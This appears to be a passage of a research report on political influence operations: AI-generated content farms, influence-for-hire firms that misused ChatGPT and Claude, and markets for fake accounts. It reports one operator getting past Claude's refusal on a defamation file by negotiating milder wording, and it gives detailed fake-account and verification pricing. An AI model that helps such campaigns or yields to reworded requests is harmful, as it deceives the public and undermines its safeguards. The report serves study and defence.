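Everyone struggled to hold attention. Individual rumors faded within days, so the election-fraud movement needed a steady supply of new ones. Rally Forge paid its daily bonus for attention rather than for text. Reconquista Germanica offered ranks and a sense of battle. A few enthusiasts also did much of the work. In the Facebook comment threads that Kreißel and colleagues studied, 5% of the accounts that liked hateful comments gave half of the likes.

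Building an audience and maintaining accounts therefore probably took more effort than writing, except for people who wrote for wages or in a language they barely knew.

### Why sincerity makes "inauthentic" hard to apply

*The Accidental Origins, Underappreciated Limits* (2021) explains that platforms' rules against coordinated behavior grew out of their work against spam. A spam filter can work without determining whether the sender believes the message. In political campaigns, participants who look the same from outside often differ in whether they believe what they post.

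| Campaign | Did participants believe the message? | Did they use fake identities? | Did someone direct them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconquista Germanica | Probably most did | Some ran several accounts | Yes |
| 2020 election-fraud rumors | Many did | Mostly not, in the cases above | No, though leaders set the frame |
| Tulsa rally | Their opposition to Trump was sincere, but their registrations were not | Some did, on the ticket forms | No |
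| Veles websites | Mostly indifferent | Yes, many posed as American news sites | Mostly not, but many shared a teacher |
| Turning Point teenagers | Their employer said so | Some did | Yes |

Gleicher, then Facebook's head of security policy, wrote that the company judged behavior rather than content and acted when people used fake accounts to mislead others about who they were. That rule covers Rally Forge's invented people, but it doesn't clearly cover a teenager who posts a scripted opinion they agree with under their real name. Turning Point Action's field director defended the work as the activism of "real people who passionately hold the beliefs they describe online". Stanford researchers found that some of the accounts Facebook removed used the real names of local students.

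The Arizona woman who spread SharpieGate is an even harder case. She posted from her own account, apparently believed the claim, and withdrew it when she learned it was wrong. Her posts were false and did damage, but they were not inauthentic.

Sincere people can also become part of someone else's deception. Russia's Internet Research Agency created groups about Black Lives Matter that attracted posts from real supporters, according to CJR's *Facebook and the dilemma of coordinated inauthentic behavior*. A platform that deletes such a group also deletes those supporters' posts. The legal scholar evelyn douek, in Berkman Klein Center's *What Does “Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior” Actually Mean?* (2020), argues that coordination and authenticity are matters of degree. Some researchers now prefer to speak of manipulation, according to Giglietto, in *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior*. This avoids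 judging anyone's sincerity but still requires deciding which kinds of persuasion count as manipulative.

### The case for treating some campaigns as politics

Political parties have always asked supporters to repeat a message. In WIRED's *What Even Is ‘Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior’ on Platforms?*, the communication researcher Shannon McGregor made this point about the Turning Point teenagers. If platforms banned organized posting by supporters, they would restrict people who have little money and no access to newspapers, while well-funded campaigns could keep buying advertisements.

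Opponents of the far right also coordinate online. The German group #ichbinhier, whose association helped produce the study of Reconquista Germanica, organizes members to post counterarguments together under news stories on Facebook. A rule against coordinated commenting would apply to both groups. Rappler reported that K-pop fans flooded the hashtag #WhiteLivesMatter with pictures of singers to drown out racist posts. Reconquista Germanica used a similar tactic against #refugeeswelcome. Anyone who approves of one campaign and condemns the other is judging the cause, or the abuse that accompanied it, rather than the method.

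The Tulsa prank can reasonably be called legitimate protest. It targeted a powerful campaign, apparently kept no one out of the arena, and became public almost at once. The main objection is that participants lied on a form to mislead the organizers. If a party paid staff to do the same thing to a small rival, it would look more like sabotage.

A reasonable way to distinguish politics from an influence operation is whether a campaign misleads the public about how many people are speaking or who they are. People who post a shared message under their own names are engaging in politics, even if a leader suggested the words. An activist who posts from five accounts is misleading the public, even if sincere, because readers will count five people. Payment alone doesn't make a campaign an influence operation, since political campaigns also pay canvassers, who normally tell people which campaign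 sent them.

This line leaves most of the people who spread claims of fraud in the 2020 election on the legitimate side, although their rumors helped bring about the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. To limit that kind of harm, a platform has to act on false claims about voting, or on the influencers who repeatedly spread them, and can't rely on a rule against fake accounts.

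## Creators who earn money from AI-made political content

The site owners in Veles copied American articles because of a language barrier. Language models and video generators have removed that barrier, so people in Pakistan, Sri Lanka and Vietnam can now make their own political content for British or American audiences. Getting paid is also simpler because Facebook, YouTube and TikTok now pay many creators directly, while the Veles sites earned money only when readers left Facebook for a page with advertisements.

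### Britain Today

A man in Pakistan earned about $1,500 a month from a Facebook page he called Britain Today, which had 192,000 followers. An Instagram account with the same name had 44,000. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, which interviewed him in Urdu and withheld his name for his safety, found that he also ran accounts devoted to Quran verses.

In the week after war broke out between the United States and Iran, one creator posted an AI-generated video of Keir Starmer, the British prime minister, in Islamic dress at a Downing Street lectern. The fake Starmer called Britain "a proud Muslim country" and praised its "rape gangs". The video got around 400,000 views on Facebook and Instagram. In other posts, he called for the deportation of all Muslims or described public prayer as an invasion.

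The man said that AI had made all of his content, even the page's name, and mentioned Grok and Google's image generator Whisk. He also said he copied footage of British protests from Twitter and TikTok. He had paid other creators for lessons and watched YouTube tutorials, one of which he sent to the reporters. In it, a creator asks Google's chatbot Gemini for trending news and pastes a summary of the war into the video editor CapCut, which turns the text into a video. The creator then uses ChatGPT to make the thumbnail. The man now has his own students and says he teaches them for free.

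When a British Muslim reporter told him how his posts harmed Muslims in Britain, he said his English was too poor to understand the posts, thanked the reporter and promised to delete them. He deleted many, but the Starmer video stayed on Instagram until Meta removed his accounts. The Bureau doubted that he could have missed so many visual clues, and it's hard to disagree, although a creator can follow the tutorial without reading the script.

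### From a trending story to a payment

A creator starts with a story that already angers people. In August 2026, for example, a wave of AI-made "news" channels on YouTube told viewers that big companies were fleeing California, according to The Next Web's *AI slop has found politics*. Once a format works, creators only need to change the details. Full Fact's *New wave of fake stories about curbs on personal freedoms* (2025) lists at least 45 new false claims, including a £500 tax on Christmas decorations, in a format that the British fact-checking group had exposed three months earlier.

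Creators then put together the script, voice and pictures. New Geopolitics' *The Infinite Slop Machine* (2026) describes a network of more than 29 YouTube accounts that used the service InVideo to combine AI narration with stock footage. Another service, Yapper.so, provides ready-made prompts and a catalog of example videos, some with view counts. Some creators use AI for only part of the work, putting a synthetic voice over real footage of a politician or paying an actor to read a script.

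The creator then posts the same video, or a slight variation, on several channels. This gives the platform more chances to recommend the video and leaves the creator with other channels if the platform removes some. *Paid actors, AI writing* (Tani, 2026), an investigation for the news site Semafor, quotes posts by Caleb Chan, whose company Virelox makes YouTube channels in bulk. Chan wrote that he had lost 95% of his channels in January but was too diversified for any single problem to bring him down.

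In 2024, Meta merged earlier schemes into its content monetization program, which pays eligible creators for public videos, stories, photos and text posts. Stuff's *Why Meta is paying for controversial content* (2026) argues that paying for a post differs from merely leaving it online, because payment gives creators a reason to make more of whatever performs well. TikTok's main monetization program accepts only accounts with at least 10,000 followers and 100,000 views in the past 30 days. It pays only for videos that last at least a minute and get at least 1,000 views.

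Some operators still earn money the older way, from advertisements on fabricated-news websites. *Facebook's News Slop Economy* (Lavigne, Desblancs-Patel and colleagues, 2026) traced 340 Facebook pages, most of them run from Vietnam, that sent readers to such sites. Google and other automated exchanges placed the ads, so Canadian companies and public bodies helped fund the network without knowing it.

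Platforms have rules against paying for the worst of this material but enforce them poorly. Meta says inflammatory content about immigration may earn less or nothing, yet the Sri Lankan course that ISD examined taught people to make money from such posts. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *New AI video tools are fuelling violent racism on TikTok* (2025) reports that AI videos of migrants being abused or killed drew millions of views on the platform, and that some of the users who posted them earned money.

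After posting, the creator checks the numbers, drops the topics that failed and makes more of the ones that worked.

### How the business selects for division

A creator who follows the numbers will end up posting divisive content if it gets more views, whatever the creator believes. Suppose a group of creators starts with equal numbers of divisive and harmless videos, and each divisive video gets twice as many views. If they divide each month's output in proportion to the previous month's views, then:

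ratio of divisive to harmless videos after n months = starting ratio × (views per divisive video ÷ views per harmless video)ⁿ

After three months the ratio of divisive videos to others is 8 to 1, so 89% of the videos are divisive. After five months it is 32 to 1, or 97%, even though none of these imaginary creators wants to divide anyone. In practice, the advantage of making divisive videos would probably shrink as more creators competed for the same angry viewers.

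Real channels change their subject, and sometimes their political side. A host known as "Felmon" attacked Donald Trump on one YouTube channel until May 2026, when the channel stopped posting as fewer of its videos became popular. A few weeks later he appeared on a pro-Trump channel, New York Reports, and complained about Democrats. The Sri Lankan course taught that political niches have the best chance of going viral quickly. More than 90% of the Facebook pages and groups that ISD connected to the course covered migration to Britain and were almost always hostile to it, but some occasionally posted in favor of immigration.

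Advertising also affects which country's arguments creators choose. In a 2025 investigation of AI-made Holocaust images, a Pakistani creator told the BBC that views from Western audiences were worth about eight times as much as views from Asian ones. Geeth Sooriyapura, who runs the Sri Lankan course, said he targeted old people because they "don't like immigrants". The audience of one of the American channels that Tani examined was 85% American and 80% over 55.

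Non-political AI content also draws views. Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues (2025), of the research group AI Forensics, found that the most-viewed AI accounts in their TikTok sample mostly posted animals, toddlers and clickbait stories. The creators in the BBC's investigation used images of Holocaust victims because history reliably drew traffic, according to a man who did not make such images himself and at first didn't know what the word "Holocaust" meant.

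### How tutorials spread the method

The site owners in Veles learned from one local teacher, but today's creators can choose among many. 404 Media's *Where Facebook's AI Slop Comes From* found people in India, Vietnam and the Philippines learning from YouTube influencers and from guides sold on Telegram. IBTimes UK's *The Rise of AI-Generated Hate* reports that Sooriyapura's academy has taught 2,500 students and that he has earned about $300,000 from anti-migrant content.

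Teaching is attractive because the fees don't depend on a platform's algorithm. Companies that sell video tools also benefit when people hope to earn money this way. Stanusch and colleagues found 38 TikTok accounts whose profiles promoted AI tools or courses, and customer reviews on Yapper.so praise the extra income. Anyone selling or promoting these tools and courses gains by exaggerating what a beginner can earn, so their figures are poor evidence of typical income.

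Courses also make separate businesses look alike. Students of the same teacher use the same tools, topics and page names, so an investigator who finds 70 nearly identical pages may be looking at the work of one owner or of 70 students who share a teacher. DeSmog's separate investigation of posts about British energy policy, *Sri Lankan ‘Grifters’ Pumping Out AI ‘Energy Policy Rage Bait’* (2026), identified a page that Sooriyapura also showed in one of his lessons. DeSmog could not tell whether he ran it.

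The evidence of a common operation is better for the anti-migrant pages. On the day of a large far-right rally in London in September 2025, the operator asked collaborators who managed the "UK pages" to report their reach.

### What researchers have counted

The largest British count comes from a study by the non-profit Reset Tech, which the Guardian reported in December 2025. According to extracts published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2025), more than 150 anonymous YouTube channels used AI scripts and British narrators to promote stories against the governing Labour party. They had 5.3 million subscribers, more than 56,000 videos and almost 1.2 billion views in 2025. The study counted channels that attacked Labour, so it can't show whether similar channels attack other parties.

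DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views*, published in March 2026, reports a larger view total but is less informative about AI. It covers 26 channels in English and Russian that mixed real news with invented events, such as the destruction of the Ukrainian port of Mykolaiv. The channels had more than 1.8 billion lifetime views, including over a billion for a single channel. Some of the accounts are years old, with one dating from 2007, and DFRLab suspects that their owners turned them into content farms only in 2025. It is not known how many of the views came before then. DFRLab saw advertisements on the videos but could not establish whether the channels received any of the money.

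AI Forensics looked for AI accounts by training TikTok to recommend them. Its researchers watched AI-made videos to the end on a new account, skipped everything else, and recorded whose posts appeared. They then checked 354 accounts daily for a month in August and September 2025. These accounts had 43,798 posts and over 4.5 billion views, an average of about 103,000 per post.

That average is probably far above what an ordinary AI account gets, because the method finds accounts that TikTok already promotes. The recommendations also drifted toward sexualized images of women, which almost a third of the accounts posted. Political content and fake news were a minority, but one account that imitated broadcasters such as ABC News got 85 million views from 1,333 videos.

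*Thousands of TikTok Deepfakes Are Attacking UK’s Prime Minister and Government* (Smith and Maitland, 2025), published by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, identified 73 TikTok accounts that had posted 6,042 videos since May 2025, typically real footage with an AI-generated voice. Thirty-nine of them announced the same nonexistent national curfew. Smith and Maitland inferred that the accounts were a network because many followed each other and posted the same videos, but they could not identify who ran it. Sixty-one accounts appeared to qualify for payments from TikTok, which would not say whether it had paid them.

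Tani came closest to naming the business behind a network. Riddance AI, a company that tracks AI-made content, had noticed around a dozen YouTube channels where real people read almost identical scripts against Democratic politicians. The channels shared music and stock phrases such as "not a rounding error", and had more than 45 million views. One presenter told Tani that he was a paid spokesman and that his broker was "Casgains", another of Chan's brands. Chan's companies had advertised for hosts, and one recent casting notice offered $26 per video.

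Chan told Semafor that Virelox was an independent publisher with a team of over 50 and had no connection to New York Reports. He said it used no AI-generated anchors and took no money from campaigns or paid clients for its content. He did not answer more detailed questions. Another presenter said that his videos expressed his own views. The evidence that AI wrote the scripts is indirect and rests mainly on their repetitive wording.

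### What a video costs and earns

Whether this work pays depends on three numbers:

profit per video = (views ÷ 1,000) × payment per 1,000 views − production cost

Reset Tech's totals work out to an average of about 21,000 views per video. In the first week of December 2025, the 28 NewsGuard accounts that were still active and seemed to qualify for payment averaged about 3,800. Smith and Maitland cite creators' reports that TikTok pays $4 to $8 per 1,000 views. None of the investigations gives a rate for YouTube, so the table below includes a more pessimistic rate of $1 per 1,000 views.

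The video-generation costs are based on prices of $0.08 to $0.40 per second, which AI Forensics collected in late 2025. The $1 cost of a synthetic voice over existing footage is an assumption.

| One-minute video | Cost | Break-even views at $1 per 1,000 | At $4 | At $8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing footage, AI voice | $1 | 1,000 | 250 | 125 |
| Fully generated, cheapest model | $4.80 | 4,800 | 1,200 | 600 |
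| Fully generated, most expensive model | $24 | 24,000 | 6,000 | 3,000 |
| Hired actor | $26 | 26,000 | 6,500 | 3,250 |

TikTok pays nothing for a video with fewer than 1,000 views, so the real break-even point there is never below that.

At $4 to $8, an average NewsGuard video would earn $15 to $30, which easily covers the cost of a synthetic voice but barely covers the cost of an actor. The 28 accounts together would have earned $2,424 to $4,848 that week. Over a month, a single owner of all 28 accounts would earn roughly $10,500 to $21,000, while 28 separate owners would earn roughly $375 to $750 each.

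Those estimates assume that TikTok pays for every view. In the AI Forensics sample, only 13% of posts met the requirements, mostly because AI clips tend to last five to eight seconds. If only 13% of NewsGuard's views counted, the average video would earn $2 to $4.

Facebook apparently pays much less per view than TikTok. At TikTok's rates, the fake Starmer speech alone would have earned $1,600 to $3,200, more than its creator said his whole page made in a month. The BBC saw screenshots in which another Pakistani account claimed $20,000 from several payment programs. It also saw a post that appeared to show 1.2 billion views over four months. If both figures covered the same period, the account earned less than two cents per 1,000 views. The BBC could not verify either creator's earnings. Another creator estimated that a page with 300,000 followers and a Western audience would earn $1,000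 a month. At such low rates, a creator can afford little beyond free tools and copied footage.

Views are also spread unevenly across videos, which an average doesn't show. Suppose a creator posts 100 videos on TikTok, of which 98 get too few views to qualify for payment and two get 100,000 each. At $4 per 1,000 views, the creator earns $800. If each video costs $1 to make, that leaves a profit of $700, but if each needs a $26 actor, the creator loses $1,800. Cheap production lets a creator profit even when 98 of 100 videos earn nothing, which may be why so many of these channels post every day.

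The calculation leaves out the creator's time, the price of lessons and the months spent building an audience large enough to qualify. It also omits the risk of losing an account, which matters for any plan to discourage creators by removing their payments. But some creators also earn money from sponsors or by selling pages. The work can be worthwhile for someone in Pakistan at rates that would not support a creator in London. The man who gave the BBC the $1,000 estimate said it was his only source of income.

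### Is this an influence operation?

There is a good case for treating these creators' work as influence operations. The creators hide who they are, pose as British patriots or local journalists, and spread invented stories about real politicians. Accounts belonging to two Reform UK politicians shared material from the Sri Lankan network, and some of the network's pages bought political advertisements, as a campaign would. New Geopolitics calls the InVideo network it describes a coordinated influence operation, although the channels look much like the commercial ones described above.

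The case for saying no is that many of these creators don't seem to care which way public discourse goes. The Vietnamese network used the same story template for politicians from opposing parties. Stuff describes "meme factories" in Asia that post in groups supporting Australia's One Nation party without really knowing who its leader is.

The second answer fits the definition better when a creator's motive is clearly financial. A business that attacks immigration but would praise it for more money is closer to a spam or fraud operation. But investigators usually see the posts long before they learn the motive, and a government could easily copy the format.

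A creator who changes sides when views fall is probably working for money. Staying on one side is much weaker evidence of motive, because a creator who is working for money also has good reason to do so if their audience is loyal and partisan.

Channels about Alberta, a Canadian province with a separatist movement, are difficult to classify. DFRLab's *AI-generated news channels spread election fraud and separatist narratives in Canada* (2025) reports that YouTube removed most of a group of AI-made Canadian news channels in 2025, after they had drawn more than five million views. By spring 2026, Ross, Steel and colleagues had found 20 YouTube channels with nearly 40 million views that promoted secession and annexation by the United States (*Slopaganda*, 2026).

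The Tyee's *Dishonest Online Campaign Support Alberta Separatism* (2026) reports that the research network behind that study called the channels a "potential covert influence operation" but could not determine the videos' country of origin or purpose. One of the study's authors said that polarizing subjects such as Alberta separatism are lucrative, according to The Star's *AI 'slopaganda' polluting Canada separatism conversation* (2026). The channels were still publishing a week after the study appeared.

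## Companies that sell influence to clients

Companies that sell influence-as-a-service earn money from clients, such as parties, ministries, businesses or politicians, while creators earn it from people watching their videos. A creator can drop a subject that fails to attract viewers, but a company has to keep promoting the one its client chose and then persuade the client that the work succeeded.

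### What the client buys

A typical package includes comments that seem to come from ordinary citizens, articles on websites made to look like news outlets, and likes and views that make a politician look popular. Some firms also sell voter research or damaging files on opponents. The firm then reports to the client on how well the campaign performed.

The firm builds the accounts, personas, websites and the software that runs them once, and can reuse them for later clients. A new client mostly needs new text, which a language model can write in almost any language. Some accounts run by STOIC, a political campaign management firm in Israel, posted about Canada and later switched to India, the United States or an Israeli trade union federation, according to OpenAI's *Operation "Zero Zeno"* (2024).

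This arrangement also hides the client, who never has to operate the accounts. When OpenAI and Meta exposed STOIC's network in May 2024, they attributed it to the firm. About a week later, the New York Times reported that Israel's Ministry of Diaspora Affairs had commissioned a campaign aimed at American lawmakers and allocated about $2 million to it. The article, reprinted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser as *Israel secretly targets U.S. lawmakers with influence campaign on Gaza War* (2024), relied on documents and four current and former members of the ministry. The ministry denied any connection to STOIC. If those sources are right, this was a state operation, but the evidence for that came from people inside the government rather than from the accounts.

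### Six cases from AI companies

OpenAI and Anthropic have described six operations that show what such businesses do with AI. The years are those of publication.

| Operator | Known size | How it came to light | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| STOIC, Israel (2024) | Hundreds of fake accounts, several websites | Outside researchers wrote about it first | Category Two |
| Unnamed service (2025) | Over 100 accounts on X and Facebook | Anthropic's automated analysis of Claude conversations | Contact with tens of thousands of real accounts, nothing viral |
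| Comm&Sense, Philippines (2025) | Five TikTok channels, dozens of TikTok commenters, more on Facebook | OpenAI does not say | Category Two |
| LKM Company, France (2026) | About 70 websites, 70 matching X accounts, over 250 commenting accounts | Anthropic's ongoing investigations in the region | Category Two |
| BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, Türkiye (2026) | About 1,000 X accounts, one news site | Anthropic's internal detection | Category Two |
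| A marketer in Kenya (2026) | Unknown, on one platform | A tip from OpenAI | Category One |

STOIC used OpenAI's models to write articles and comments and to invent personas by age, gender and location. It also asked for personal information about Israelis who had commented on the union federation, but the models refused to provide it. The work was careless. Several accounts shared the same AI-generated face, and sometimes two of them replied to the same post. One comment about Qatar "buying up" America appeared under a post about Donald Trump's taste in music. The YouTube channel for the Canadian campaign had one video, with no views. OpenAI wrote in its announcement, *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations*, that it had disrupted "the activity, not the company".

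Comm&Sense, a marketing company in the Philippines, asked ChatGPT to suggest themes for replies to posts about Philippine politics. It then had ChatGPT write comments in bulk, typically of up to ten words, that praised President Bongbong Marcos or mocked Vice President Sara Duterte. OpenAI found thousands of these comments, most of which got no reaction. One news post had several hundred comments from the firm and about 23,000 others. After OpenAI banned the accounts, the firm apparently tried several times to come back.

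A Kenyan marketer, who seems to have worked alone, supplied talking points and had Claude turn them into batches of exactly 50 tweets that looked spontaneous. Many praised the energy minister for stopping an increase in electricity prices, and others claimed that the opposition was falling apart. The marketer used the same template for retail brands, with a link in every fifth post. Anthropic thought the political work plausibly served the ruling coalition but could not identify a client.

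The unnamed service used AI more extensively. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes how Claude looked at real users' posts and decided whether each persona should like, share, comment on or ignore them. The operator kept a structured record for every persona so that its opinions and history stayed consistent. The Hacker News (2025) reports that at least four campaigns ran on this system. For example, personas promoted the United Arab Emirates as a place to do business and supported political figures in Kenya. Personas had instructions to reply with humor or sarcasm if someone accused them of being bots. Anthropic found that the messages resembled those of state-affiliated campaigns but did not confirm that any state was involved.

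LKM Company, a digital advertising agency, automated a network of fake news sites. Its software had Claude write or rewrite articles in a fixed format, and the network published at least 8,913 of them in about 20 languages under the names of invented journalists. Sometimes Claude rewrote the same news story with opposite political slants for different audiences. Anthropic concluded that the slant depended on who was paying, and found signs that one or more customers had a stake in the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda. But it could not identify any customer, and only 318 of the articles, less than 4%, were about Congo. The others may have been work for other clients or camouflage. The format was also meant to raise the sites' search rankings, which an advertising agency could sell as a separate service.

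The Malaysian platform covered the most stages of an operation. Its operator used Claude to build a system that profiled voters in all 222 parliamentary constituencies from census and electoral data, focusing on race, religion and royalty. Claude also helped build the software that ran the fake accounts, rewrote articles for a fake outlet called Malaysia Pulse, and worked on invented intelligence files about an opposition politician and civil society groups. Claude refused some requests, including after it identified one file as political defamation, but the operator negotiated milder wording and carried on. The operator also sought a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, apparently without success.

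Anthropic traced this platform to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, an Istanbul company that it said sold access to customers. BBS Teknoloji rejected the allegations, according to 12punto's *Anthropic’ten Türkiye bağlantılı seçim manipülasyonu iddiası* (2026). DonanımHaber's *Anthropic’ten Türk şirketine seçim manipülasyonu suçlaması* reports that the company blamed a similarity of names. If that is true, the platform existed but someone else sold it. The Malaysian government has asked Anthropic for more information, according to Tjekdet's *AI-chatbot blev misbrugt til at sprede politisk propaganda* (2026).

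### The market for fake accounts and engagement

A firm that sells influence can buy accounts in bulk instead of creating them. Wholesalers openly sell accounts, followers, likes, comments and views online, and often use the same bots for commercial and political customers. In 2019 NATO StratCom COE, a research center in Riga, estimated that more than 90% of purchased engagement served commercial purposes. It also found fake engagement bought for 721 political pages and 52 official government pages, including the accounts of two presidents.

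The center regularly tests this market by buying from it. Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts (2026) describe the latest round in *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*. In late 2025, they published 126 non-political posts from fake accounts and ordered engagement from ten sellers. For €252, they received about 99,000 likes, comments, shares and views from 30,011 fake accounts. They then checked how much of this engagement the platforms removed.

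The last column below is a calculation from their figures:

cost of accounts that last = number wanted × price per account ÷ share that survives five weeks

| Platform | Price per fake account | Accounts removed after five weeks | Fake engagement left after four weeks | Cost of 1,000 accounts that last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | €0.008 | 22% | 84% | €10 |
| X | €0.013 | 82% | 43% | €72 |
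| TikTok | €0.072 | 4% | 68% or 83% (the source gives both) | €75 |
| Facebook | €0.086 | 39% | 79% | €141 |
| YouTube | €0.067 | 55% | 56% | €149 |
| Bluesky | €0.116 | 55% | 100% | €258 |
| VKontakte (Russia) | €0.715 | 96% | 70% | €17,900 |

On average, the platforms removed 50.4% of the accounts, the highest rate in the series. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts and Haiduchyk, 2024) reported 15% for the previous round, though the later edition gives that figure as 13%. Part of the rise comes from VKontakte, whose removal rate went from 2% to 96%. Without VKontakte, the latest average would be about 43%.

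X removed four out of five fake accounts, but they were so cheap that buying enough to have a thousand that stayed up would still cost only €72. On VKontakte, where both the price and the removal rate are high, it would cost about 250 times as much. These costs are for crude bots. A carefully managed persona may last longer, and making it look like a real person would cost far more than the account.

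Removing an account doesn't always remove its likes. VKontakte deleted almost all the fake accounts but left 70% of the engagement in place, so a client checking the post a month later would have seen most of what they had paid for.

Phone numbers are one of the main costs of creating accounts. Most platforms send a code by text message to each new user, and vendors with large banks of SIM cards sell the use of their numbers. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025) introduced an index that tracks the daily price of this service for more than 500 platforms in 197 countries. University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives average prices per verification for the year to July 2025:

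- By country: $4.93 in Japan, $3.24 in Australia, $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $0.08 in Russia. The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and photo ID rules.
- By platform: $1.02 for WhatsApp and $0.89 for Telegram, but only about $0.10 for X and Instagram.

When the Cambridge team tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, phone numbers from one large vendor worked 21% of the time, while another's worked over 90% of the time. Such differences in quality may explain why a finished X account in the Riga experiment cost less than a single verification in the Cambridge index.

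The Cambridge researchers also looked at prices in the 30 days before 61 national elections. The price of a verification rose by an average of 12% for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp, which show users' phone numbers, so someone posing as a local needs a local number. They found no similar increase for Facebook or Instagram, where an account registered in one country can easily pose as a resident of another. The researchers suspect that influence operations caused the increase. This is plausible, but the price data don't identify the buyers, and scammers might also be busier before an election.

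The sellers don't seem to be very rich. Latvia's Financial Intelligence Unit, which analyzed the Riga team's cryptocurrency payments, found that one apparently Russian seller had received about $265,000 at a single address in 26 months. A seller labeled as British had received about $124,000 in 1,307 payments, or roughly $95 each. Both probably have other addresses. The investigators could trace only four of the ten payments to a seller, because payment services had mixed the rest with other customers' money.

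### Why so few real people see the posts

None of the five rated cases got above Category Two. The simplest explanation is that fake accounts mostly talk to each other. STOIC's accounts replied to STOIC's posts, and Comm&Sense's commenters, who typically had ten followers or fewer, posted under its own videos. Accounts with no real followers have no audience of their own, however many there are. In an analysis by Cyabra, a company that detects fake accounts, Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues likewise report that closed networks produce a lot of content but often fail to connect with real people.

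Another handicap is that the client chooses the message. A firm hired to praise an energy minister can't switch to attacking immigration to get more views. A creator who loses viewers also loses income within weeks, while a firm on a fixed fee may not lose any until its contract comes up for renewal.

A firm can reach more people by having its fake accounts reply to posts that already have an audience. Cyabra found that newer fake accounts increasingly comment under posts by journalists and influencers, with AI-written replies that fit the conversation. After Russian drones entered Polish airspace in September 2025, Cyabra classified 22% of the 3,622 profiles it analyzed as fake. Cyabra also sells protection against such accounts, so it has a commercial interest in finding them sophisticated. The unnamed service that Anthropic banned in 2025 used about a hundred accounts in a similar way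 to make contact with tens of thousands of real ones. That contact may only have been a persona liking someone's post, and Anthropic did not show that anyone changed their mind.

Advertising is a more direct way to reach people. The Riga team spent €130 on ads from purchased fake accounts and got 206,234 views, or about €0.63 per 1,000. That is about ten times the price of fake views on X, which cost about €0.06 per 1,000, but the ad views presumably came from real people. Only 200 of the ad views led to a like.

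The published cases probably understate what the industry can do. Anthropic stopped LKM's network before it could build an audience, and OpenAI disrupted some of STOIC's work on the Indian election within 24 hours. Firms that avoid these two companies' models, or use them only for innocent-looking tasks, would not appear in the sample. For-hire operators have also done better when they deceived editors instead of posting comments. The campaign for the alleged cult leader in Argentina reached Category Four that way.

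An operation that reaches few people can still serve a client's purpose. A client may want to bury critical comments, raise a website in search results or make a politician's account look popular to journalists and donors. Fake engagement can do some of this even if no real person reads the posts.

### Are clients buying inflated numbers?

Firms may deceive their clients as well as the public, by presenting engagement from their own bots as evidence of success. This could explain why clients keep paying for campaigns that seem to reach so few people.

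Companies that sell influence can overstate their results because clients see counts of views and followers but usually can't tell how many are real. The Malaysian platform's dashboards tracked the likes and views its fake accounts produced, and one, for a senior government official's account, showed figures in the millions. Anthropic could not verify these numbers, which came from the operator's own tools. Comm&Sense used ChatGPT to write sales pitches and statistical analyses of its campaign, probably for its current client and future ones. Its TikTok channels had between 6,000 and 12,000 followers each, and some videos showed over a million views while others had fewer than 100. OpenAI advised caution about all these figures because so many of the comments were fake.

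These companies could make large profits. Anthropic saw a request on the Malaysian platform for one million artificial views on the prime minister's account. The Riga team found that €10 bought 156,000 views on X, and at that price a million would cost about €64. A firm that charged a client for a million real views and delivered artificial ones would keep almost the entire fee. STOIC's fake accounts had a little over 40,000 followers, and Meta thought many of those might be bots. If the ministry spent the full $2 million on that campaign, it paid about $50 per follower.

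Even ordinary customers of the wholesale market often get less than they order. In the latest Riga experiment, sellers delivered an average of 76.5% of the purchased engagement within three days, down from 96% a year earlier. The team also paid for comments under its own TikTok advertisements and received none.

None of this shows that a client was fooled. Whoever requested the million views openly asked for artificial ones, so they knew what they would get. Some clients presumably want fake popularity and think it is worth the price. Others may not care much whether the numbers are real. For example, an official who has to justify a budget could find an impressive dashboard as useful as the firm does, and use it to mislead their boss.

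Firms also have reasons to be honest, because several of them do ordinary marketing, and a retailer will notice if a campaign doesn't sell anything. A political client has no such test until election day, and even then can't tell how much the campaign contributed to the result.

It is therefore plausible that firms deceive their clients, but the six cases don't show how common this is. Better evidence would include both a firm's report to its client and the social media platform's count of how many real people saw the posts. None of the investigations has both. Until one does, it makes sense to treat firms' claims about their own power as advertising, including the Malaysian platform's description of itself as "military-grade".

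## Lone operators and political movements using AI

Lone operators and political movements usually have no paying client, or none that investigators have found. They still have to keep a large volume of posts consistent with one political line, a job that firms and ministries give to managers. Some now leave much of it to a script, a shared file or an app.

### A one-person news factory in Bangladesh

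The operator behind the 29 Claude accounts worked from Gaibandha District and invented Bengali news stories that favored the Awami League, which lost power after the uprising of July 2024. The party can't campaign openly because Bangladesh has banned its activities, as Manab Zamin's *আওয়ামী লীগের পক্ষে ভুয়া খবর ছড়ানোর নেটওয়ার্ক শনাক্ত, ২৯ অ্যাকাউন্ট বন্ধ* (2026) notes. The stories smeared the party's opponents, including the Bangladesh Nationalist Party and student protest leaders, as foreign agents or as people who would govern like the Taliban.

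Anthropic describes a pipeline that needed little attention once the operator had built it. A custom program repeatedly prompted Claude for 15 headlines, three detailed stories and 15 prompts for an image generator. The operator stored the results in cloud folders and turned them into audio and video, and a second script scheduled the videos on YouTube weeks or months ahead. According to the operator, the material was for nonstop livestreams on Facebook, YouTube and TikTok, aimed at rural supporters with limited literacy. The operator knew the stories were false and wrote that "no one knows the news is fake".

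Anthropic reports at least 1,500 headlines, 300 stories and 1,500 image prompts. Those totals equal exactly 100 batches of 15 headlines, 3 stories and 15 image prompts, so Anthropic may have calculated them from the number of batches it saw. One hundred batches across 29 accounts is only three or four per account, which suggests that the true total was higher or that the operator gave up each account quickly.

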